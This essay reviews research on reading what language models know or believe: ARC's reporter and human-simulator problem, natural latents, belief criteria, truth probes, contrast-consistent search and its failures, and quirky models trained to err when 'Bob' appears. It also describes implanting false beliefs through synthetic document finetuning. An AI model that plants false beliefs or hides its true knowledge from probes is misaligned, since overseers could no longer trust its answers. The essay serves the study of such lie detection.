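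How much the reporter has to reveal depends on what people expected to be true. In another of the report's examples, someone has filled a man's brain with tiny machines. If we ask him for a number between 1 and 10 and he says "7", the reporter may call this random, even if the machines influenced his choice, because people had no better explanation for such choices. But if he says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume that he learned this and remembers it. If the machines worked out the answer and made him say it, the reporter must not tell us that he learned it at school.

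The approach is less convincing when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes it. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and his co-authors would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should say that there was no miasma, although people might blame miasma. Christiano and his co-authors wouldn't accept either case as a decisive test, because the idea of miasma is too vague to give clear answers.

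The answer about the party helps people predict who else might be ill, but it could also lead them to drain a marsh. A translation that keeps a concept's role in explaining illness may therefore still mislead people about what to do. Narrow elicitation leaves such questions aside, which is reasonable for diamonds and chairs but works less well for anything people understand about as poorly as they once understood flu.

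### Concepts that two models must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to prove that some translations must exist. They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is one that a model uses but nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. They ask when someone with the first model can be sure that the second model's latent variables determine one of the first model's, whatever the second model is like.

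Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable in a person's model. The variable has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough on its own to work out $\Lambda$.

In symbols, these are

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

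for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A variable that meets both is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as an example. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the details of one chunk tell us nothing about the details of a distant one.

In a simpler example from an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, one person draws some green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to a friend, who adds new purple lines at random. The two pictures share only the green lines.

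To see why a predictor must have this concept, suppose that each of two pictures contains one green line and one purple line, and that each line is upright or level. The green line always points the same way in both pictures, while an independent coin toss determines the direction of each purple line. We assume that the predictor's latent variable also meets the mediation condition, but it may otherwise take any form.

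Every value of the predictor's variable must determine whether the green line is upright or level. Suppose one value left an even chance of each. By mediation, the two pictures would be independent given that value, so 25% of the time the first would have an upright green line and the second a level one. But the green lines never differ. So if the variable has 1,000 values, we can in principle label each of them "upright" or "level".

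This shows that a natural latent is enough for the guarantee. It is also necessary, because a predictor could use either the first or the second observation as its latent variable. Either choice trivially meets the mediation condition. The person's variable can be translated in both cases only if each observation determines it.

### What happens when the conditions fail

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it twice. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. A person explains the flips by which coin was picked. This variable meets the mediation condition, because once we know the coin, we learn nothing more about the second flip from the first. But it isn't redundant, because after a single head there is still a 25% chance that the coin is the one that favours tails.

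A predictor could model the flips without the idea of two coins. Its latent variable could be the result of the first flip, combined with the rule that the second flip matches the first 62.5% of the time. It would predict the flips as well as the person does. But if we asked it which coin was in use, its latent variable would not contain the answer.

When the conditions fail, translation isn't guaranteed, but it may still be possible, since the predictor might happen to use the concept of a coin too. The guarantee weakens gradually. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable is from being redundant by how much uncertainty about it remains after one observation, and show that if little remains, the other model's variable nearly determines this one. In our example, a single flip leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the coin. If each observation were a batch of 1,000 flips, almost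 no uncertainty would remain, and any predictor that met the mediation condition would have to keep track of which coin it was.

Wentworth and Lorell think that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do unless they already divided the world up much as adults do. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and separately trained networks often have similar internal representations. This is decent evidence against a total mismatch, but ARC worries about the parts of a network that nobody has managed to interpret.

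Even where the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it doesn't limit how hard the translation is to compute. The list of labels for the predictor's values might be enormous, or finding the right label might be as hard as breaking a code. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but we want to question a predictor mainly because it predicts some things better than we do.

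Whether the theorem applies to the diamond depends on which observations we choose. Suppose they are two frames of the video. If the fake is perfect, neither frame shows whether the stone is real, so the presence of the diamond isn't redundant and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor represents it. Each frame does show whether there appears to be a diamond, which is the human simulator's answer. A guarantee about the diamond itself would require at least two observations that can each distinguish a diamond from a fake, such as the stone's density and how well it conducts heat. A thief who could fool every test we knew of would remove that guarantee too.

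## What would make a language model's state a belief

One of Christiano and colleagues' signs that a predictor knows something is a feature that varies with that thing and lowers the predictor's loss. This sign is harder to apply to a language model, because it predicts text, and what people write depends on what they believe as well as on what is true. Suppose a novel includes letters from a sailor who is sure that whales are fish. To predict the letters, the model has to keep track of his opinions, so a feature that marks "whales are fish" as something he would say lowers the loss. In an encyclopaedia, the same feature would mark mostly true sentences, since encyclopaedia writers tend to write those. Someone who tested it only on encyclopaedias couldn't tell whether it tracked what is true or what the writer would say.

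Some critics doubt that language models have any truth-tracking feature. Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. A language model might also track the truth because this helps it predict text. They think it is an open question whether any model does.

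### Four conditions

Decision theorists infer people's beliefs from the bets they prefer, but a language model can't receive a payout and may have no desire for one. Researchers can read and change all of its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The table's examples of failure to meet these conditions are invented.

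| Condition | What it requires | A state that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe that reads the state is mostly right about settled facts the model should have learned | It is high for long sentences, true or false |
| Coherence | The readings respect logic and survive rewording | It is high for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | It is high for true sentences about cities and low for true sentences about numbers |
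| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to output | It varies with the truth, but reversing it changes none of the model's answers |

Requiring accuracy may seem too strict, since someone who is badly informed still has beliefs. If a model were trained entirely on lies, its false beliefs would be reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but think accuracy is a more practical requirement than reasonableness, because it is very hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why the model performs well, which true beliefs do better than merely reasonable ones.

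But a state can look accurate without tracking truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. A larger dataset would fix this fault, but researchers still have to test probes on sentences whose truth nobody seriously disputes. On such sentences, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so a probe that scores well may be tracking one of those properties instead.

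We can test whether a state is coherent without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Contrast-consistent search, a method for training probes without labels, relies mainly on this idea. However, a state can be coherent without tracking truth. It might instead track what most Westerners believe, or what is true in a particular fictional world.

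Requiring a model to represent truth uniformly across subjects mainly helps the people studying it. If a probe trained on geography also works on arithmetic, we have some reason to trust it on subjects where we don't know the answer. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still track it, but we wouldn't know where to look for it in a new subject. The early evidence is mildly discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false sentences seemed to differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

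We can test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and observing the output. Suppose we tell a model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the activations that seemed to encode its truth, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". It is harder to say how the output should change in general, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. Truthful and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs, but they would use them to say different things.

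A human simulator, a state that tracks what a well-informed person would say, could still meet all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, coherent if the person was, uniform across subjects, and very useful for predicting text. The conditions rule out many cruder states that only resemble beliefs, but to rule out this one, we would need sentences about which the model knows better than well-informed people do, and those are difficult to label.

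### From belief to knowledge

Even a genuine belief need not be knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, take five definitions from epistemology and work out what each would require of a language model:

- True belief, as long as the model's other beliefs fit with it.
- Justified true belief, where the justification can come from the model or from a method for inspecting it.
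- Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is a basic state and not belief with something added.
- Linda Zagzebski's view that knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as caring about the truth.
- A practical view based on J. L. Austin, on which what matters is whether the belief can be relied on for the purpose at hand.

The definitions can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model states that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also states that no mammal lays eggs. On the first definition, the contradiction counts against its knowing that platypuses lay eggs. On the practical view, it might know this well enough to help a zookeeper. If we ask the model to justify its answer, it will probably give convincing reasons, but those reasons may have had no part in producing the answer. Zagzebski's definition is the hardest to apply, because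 it is unclear what would count as a language model caring about the truth.

Fierro and colleagues found inconsistencies and gaps in how language model researchers use the word "knowledge". They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. A survey like this can show that the two fields define the word differently, but an experimenter still has to choose a definition.

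Another option is to drop definitions made for people. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a separate concept of knowledge for language models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, instead argues that they can have what Martin Davies calls tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour that the rule describes. A model might tacitly know where Paris is if one state caused it to produce fifty different sentences about the city's location, but it would not if it had memorised each sentence separately. This requirement is close to the condition of use, and it does not involve justification or love of truth.

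### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, chose a definition they could compute. A model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores correct answers above wrong ones. If $A$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$, including different wordings, $W$ is the set of plausible wrong answers, and $S$ is a method of scoring answers, then

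$$K = \text{the share of pairs } (a, w) \in A \times W \text{ for which } S(q,a) > S(q,w)$$

A score of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. Because the definition depends on $S$, it can be used to directly compare what a model shows with what it holds inside. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to words. One uses the probability that the model would write the answer, another adjusts this for the answer's length, and a third shows the model the answer and uses the probability that it would call the answer "True". The internal method is a linear probe that estimates the chance that the answer is correct from the model's activations after it has processed the question and answer.

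The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a musical work or who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that it would learn to recognise correct answers rather than learn the tested facts itself.

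One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
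| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in three pairs when ranked by the model's probability of writing it, in five when ranked by the probability of calling it "True", and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

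The probe scored higher than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best external method's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct wording had come up and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

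This bears on the sailor's letters. The probability a model gives an answer is its estimate of how likely that answer is to come next in the text, and the wrong answers were mostly ones the model itself tended to produce. A feature that separates correct answers from these tracks something other than how likely people are to say them. The information was also of some practical use, since picking the answer the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

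"Perfect knowledge" is too strong a name for what the experiment found, though. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it gave "Volvo", which is also correct, only 8%. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't check related facts, such as whether a model that knows the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. It is doubtful that the most deeply hidden facts count as beliefs by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, because the model uses them so little when it answers. They are better described as accessible information, which a linear probe can extract but the model mostly can't express in the text it generates. Gekhman and colleagues tested only small models because of the cost, so the size of the gap could be quite different in today's largest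 models.

### Training a model to believe something false

Another way to study belief is to create one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe 24 falsehoods and then measured how deep each belief went. Since they chose the falsehoods themselves, they knew what a model that had really come to believe one should say. The falsehoods came in four kinds:

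- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- false but conceivable events that the training data contradicted, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

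The researchers compared three methods of implanting a false fact, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the best of 20 written by another model. The second, AlphaEdit, makes precise changes to the parameters that link a subject to a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, further trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if the false fact were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

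To test whether a belief generalised, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Beliefs produced by the instruction and by the documents both generalised well to such tasks. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged.

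Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a falsehood either through an instruction or through training on documents. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the errors in a passage that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. Models that had only received an instruction often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning also had a negligible effect in a test of six falsehoods on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, even with up to 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments) of critical thinking. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still decided on 450°F.

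The egregious errors were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. It is hard to say what this model believes about gravity, because its state meets the condition of use when it solves problems but fails the condition of coherence across the two tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on the model's activations for true and false answers to general knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either the instruction or the documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was one of the most egregious errors.

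In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted to the test set, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to see whether it could classify the last one. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but with document training it missed all those about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events.

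So no probe of this type could distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge, though the others remained detectably different. That difference doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because it might have stored a claim like "cakes bake at 450°F" as true but surprising. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed.

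### Whether the believer is the model or a character

So far, this section has assumed that the beliefs belong to the model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different account, in which a model first learns from its training text to play many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives personas an important role in determining what the believer is, because they have stable beliefs, values and traits. It also suggests that each persona may correspond to a stable region of the model's activation space. If personas are the believers, the sailor and the Assistant each have beliefs about whales, and there may be no further fact about what the model believes.

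*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) separates the character from the model even further. It argues that a character's mind emerges in the conversation as the user and the model each try to predict the other. That mind doesn't belong to any particular model, since several models could take turns sustaining the same character. The paper holds that we should attribute mental states to the character because this lets us predict the conversation efficiently. But if we switched models halfway through, the character's manner might stay the same while its knowledge of Volvo buses changed. At least some of what a character can get right depends on the model that produces it.

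We could ask whether beliefs predict anything, whoever holds them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They asked about each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets at stated odds. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. Because a single number could otherwise encode almost any behaviour, they required the chance of each choice to rise or fall steadily with it.

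For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses predicted the order of the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. For capable models, these results are fairly strong evidence against that doubt.

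This result doesn't show whose beliefs they are, however. The prompts changed how the question was asked but not which character answered it, so a consistent Assistant would produce the same result as a consistent model. Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while, then generated several continuations from that point. They found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, and conclude that attributing beliefs to a single run of a model, not to the model as a whole, will sometimes be useful.

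The invented documents used to implant false facts were written in the style of textbooks and news reports, not as replies from the Assistant, yet the Assistant used the false claims in its code and defended them in arguments. The simplest explanation is that the different voices draw on a shared store of facts, so training on one voice changes the facts available to the others. If each character had its own separate beliefs, we wouldn't expect training on a fake newspaper article to change what the Assistant believes about cakes.

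The instruction seems to have worked more like an assigned role. The model acted on the false claim until challenged, then often went back to the truth, which it must have retained. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports something similar about identity. When told to play a human, Llama 3.3 70B often took on the role immediately, but when asked directly, it seemed to be aware that it was role-playing. In one reply it introduced itself as a researcher and then mentioned its training data.

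The instruction still caused the standard truth probe to classify the false claim as true, even though the model had the means to reject it. This suggests that the probe was at least partly detecting what counted as true in the conversation. A model that writes a debate between a flat-earther and an astronomer presumably needs to represent what each of them accepts, and perhaps also the actual shape of the Earth. Marks and Tegmark's evidence that the direction of truth varies with the type of sentence also makes it unlikely that one simple feature represents all of this.

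The evidence therefore favours a shared store of facts over entirely separate believers, but it doesn't show whether the store contains beliefs in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. An experimenter could test this by reversing the model's representation of a fact and checking what several characters then say. If the astronomer, the Assistant and a liar who wants to mislead us all changed their answers in ways that fit their aims, the model would be using one belief in all three roles.

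## Reading knowledge from a language model's activations

An experimenter who wants to reverse a model's representation of a fact first has to find it, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes can extract a lot of information about which statements are true, but it has proved much harder to show that a probe reads what the model itself holds true rather than what some speaker in the text would say.

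### What a successful probe shows

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that they can confidently label true or false. They run each statement $x$ through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually those for the last word. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so only the activations near the end can reflect the whole sentence. The result is a long list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

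$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For example, if there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and no constant, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the labels but does not change the language model. The trained weights define a direction in activation space, and the researchers check whether new true statements lie further along it than new false ones.

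If they do, the activations contain information about truth that a linear probe can read, but the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle invests according to his own predictions, so the forecasts aren't his beliefs. Similarly, a probe may combine activations in a way that nothing later in the model does, and what it reads would then fail the condition of use.

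The labels are a problem too. Because people supply them, a probe may turn out to be a small human simulator.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read knowledge from a model's activations without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer. They write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and look for a direction in the activations that puts the two versions on opposite sides.

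One version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", an obvious difference that has nothing to do with truth. The method removes this difference by averaging the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracting that average from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" versions. The table shows this for two questions and a single activation, with invented values. The "Yes" versions average 5 and the "No" versions average 1.

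| Question and answer | Is the answer right? | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | 0 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | No | 4 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | Yes | 2 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, the "Yes" versions have the highest values whether or not they are right. Afterwards, the right answers have a value of 1 and the wrong ones −1.

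The probe then gives a probability $p^+$ to the "Yes" version and $p^-$ to the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all the questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

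| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that the probabilities aren't degrees of belief. Moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss however unsure the model is. The loss doesn't allow for statements that are neither true nor false, either. *The Trilemma of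 Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, common sense and questions about short passages. They left one model out of the averages because its training had covered most of the datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search was also less sensitive to the wording of the question.

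In the most interesting test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, which the model was meant to imitate. Most of the models weren't misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Here the probe did separate what the activations contained from the model's answers. The result came from a single model and a mild form of deception, but it suggested that a probe could find the truth in a network without being given labels for what was true.

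### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other rule for assigning "yes" or "no" to questions. For example, a rule could assign "yes" to every question with an even number of letters, which includes both "Is snow cold?" and "Is fire cold?" A probe can match any such rule by setting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the rule assigns "yes", and the reverse when it assigns "no". Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the lowest possible value.

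A second theorem starts from any probe. For each question on which we want a different answer, we replace both probabilities by one minus themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This flips the answer but doesn't change the loss, if we use the version that Farquhar and colleagues corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. We can therefore produce any set of answers with the same loss, so we can't use the loss to rule any of them out.

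These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't count letters unless the activations encode the count in a suitable way. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out most in the activations, so the researchers added other features and checked whether the method found those instead.

The researchers tested the probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In the second, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which the researchers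 had chosen at random. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive or negative.

In a third experiment, the task was to pick the topic of a short text. The prompt showed Alice answering several examples correctly, except that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't state her opinion on the new text being tested. Almost half of the probes answered incorrectly, as Alice would, on new texts about companies, while doing well on all the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

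Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. Nothing in the unsupervised method favored that information. The consistency term may have contributed little, since a standard technique that finds the direction of greatest variation, without using consistency, gave mostly the same answers.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the Alice experiment may have tracked her opinion, or may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in her stated opinion. The third experiment is harder to explain by word matching. Under either explanation, the method fails to separate what the model holds true from what a speaker would say.

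Levinstein and Herrmann argue that extra consistency conditions would rule out some features but not isolate truth. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is true and commonly believed, rather than just whether it is true. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1, so this probe is perfectly consistent too. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could check each one to find the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. That seems more likely, and the number should grow as models get better at imitating people.

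The method also had trouble with negation, the one piece of logic it relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", using a model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes reached a very low loss but were between 50% and 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. They had learned to detect the word "not", the kind of difference that the subtraction step should remove, possibly because they weren't linear. Subtracting the averages makes the two groups equal on average, but a nonlinear probe can still pick up other differences between them.

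*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the subtraction step to try to fix the method. It also notes the underlying difficulty that once the most prominent difference is removed, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

### Models that err when Bob is in the prompt

Labels may still be useful if a probe trained on easy, trustworthy cases also works on hard, untrustworthy ones. The closest test of this is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve kinds of question, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when it was "Bob".

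Bob's mistakes follow rules. When adding numbers, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 21 + 34 = 65. In geography, he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and Chicago in the south.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with only Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The easy questions involved large cities or sums of small numbers. In the test, a probe's answers would match Bob's if it had learned to read what the model was about to say, and differ from his if it had learned to read the right answer.

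They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on average against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap that it recovered was

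$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

or 75% from the unrounded figures. When only the name changed and not the difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

Results varied a lot around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres but only 40% for a set of science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, presumably because the model has to have determined what it will output by then.

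Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is a poor result for the method, because its supposed advantage was that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple form of the anomaly detection Christiano had proposed. They recorded the probes' readings at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any new question with an unusual pattern of readings. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the three kinds of question for which the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it wasn't just detecting his name.

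This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving another speaker's wrong one. Some prompts asked "Does Bob think that...?", so the model's output correctly reported Bob's opinion, and the probe still found the fact. But the experiment separates the truth only from what Bob would say. Alice was always right, so a probe that detected "what Alice would say" or "what a careful person would say" would have scored the same. The hard questions were hard only for the models, since the researchers needed to know the answers to score the probes. The models had also learned the facts before they were trained to err, and most of the experiments used a training method that changes a model only slightly. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%, on a set of models that left out the largest.

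### Directions that change during a conversation

Mallen and colleagues' probes were unaffected by a speaker whose pattern of errors was set during training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied speakers whose views come from the conversation itself, mainly using the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters).

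They first trained a probe on basic science questions with no earlier conversation. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of wrong answers, the probe's readings reversed, and false answers scored as factual. The probe had evidently learned to detect something closer to the answer the model was supposed to give than to the true answer. For the later experiments, they therefore added opposite-day examples, labeled by what was really true, to the training data. They wanted a direction that would still distinguish true answers from false ones when the model was only following an instruction to answer wrongly.

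That direction reversed too. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written, a published one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They measured the margin by which the probe scored the factual answer above the other one. To use invented scores, if the factual answer scored 3 and the other −2, the margin would be 5. If the scores then changed to −1 and 2, it would be −3. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way, as the table of its accuracy shows.

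| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

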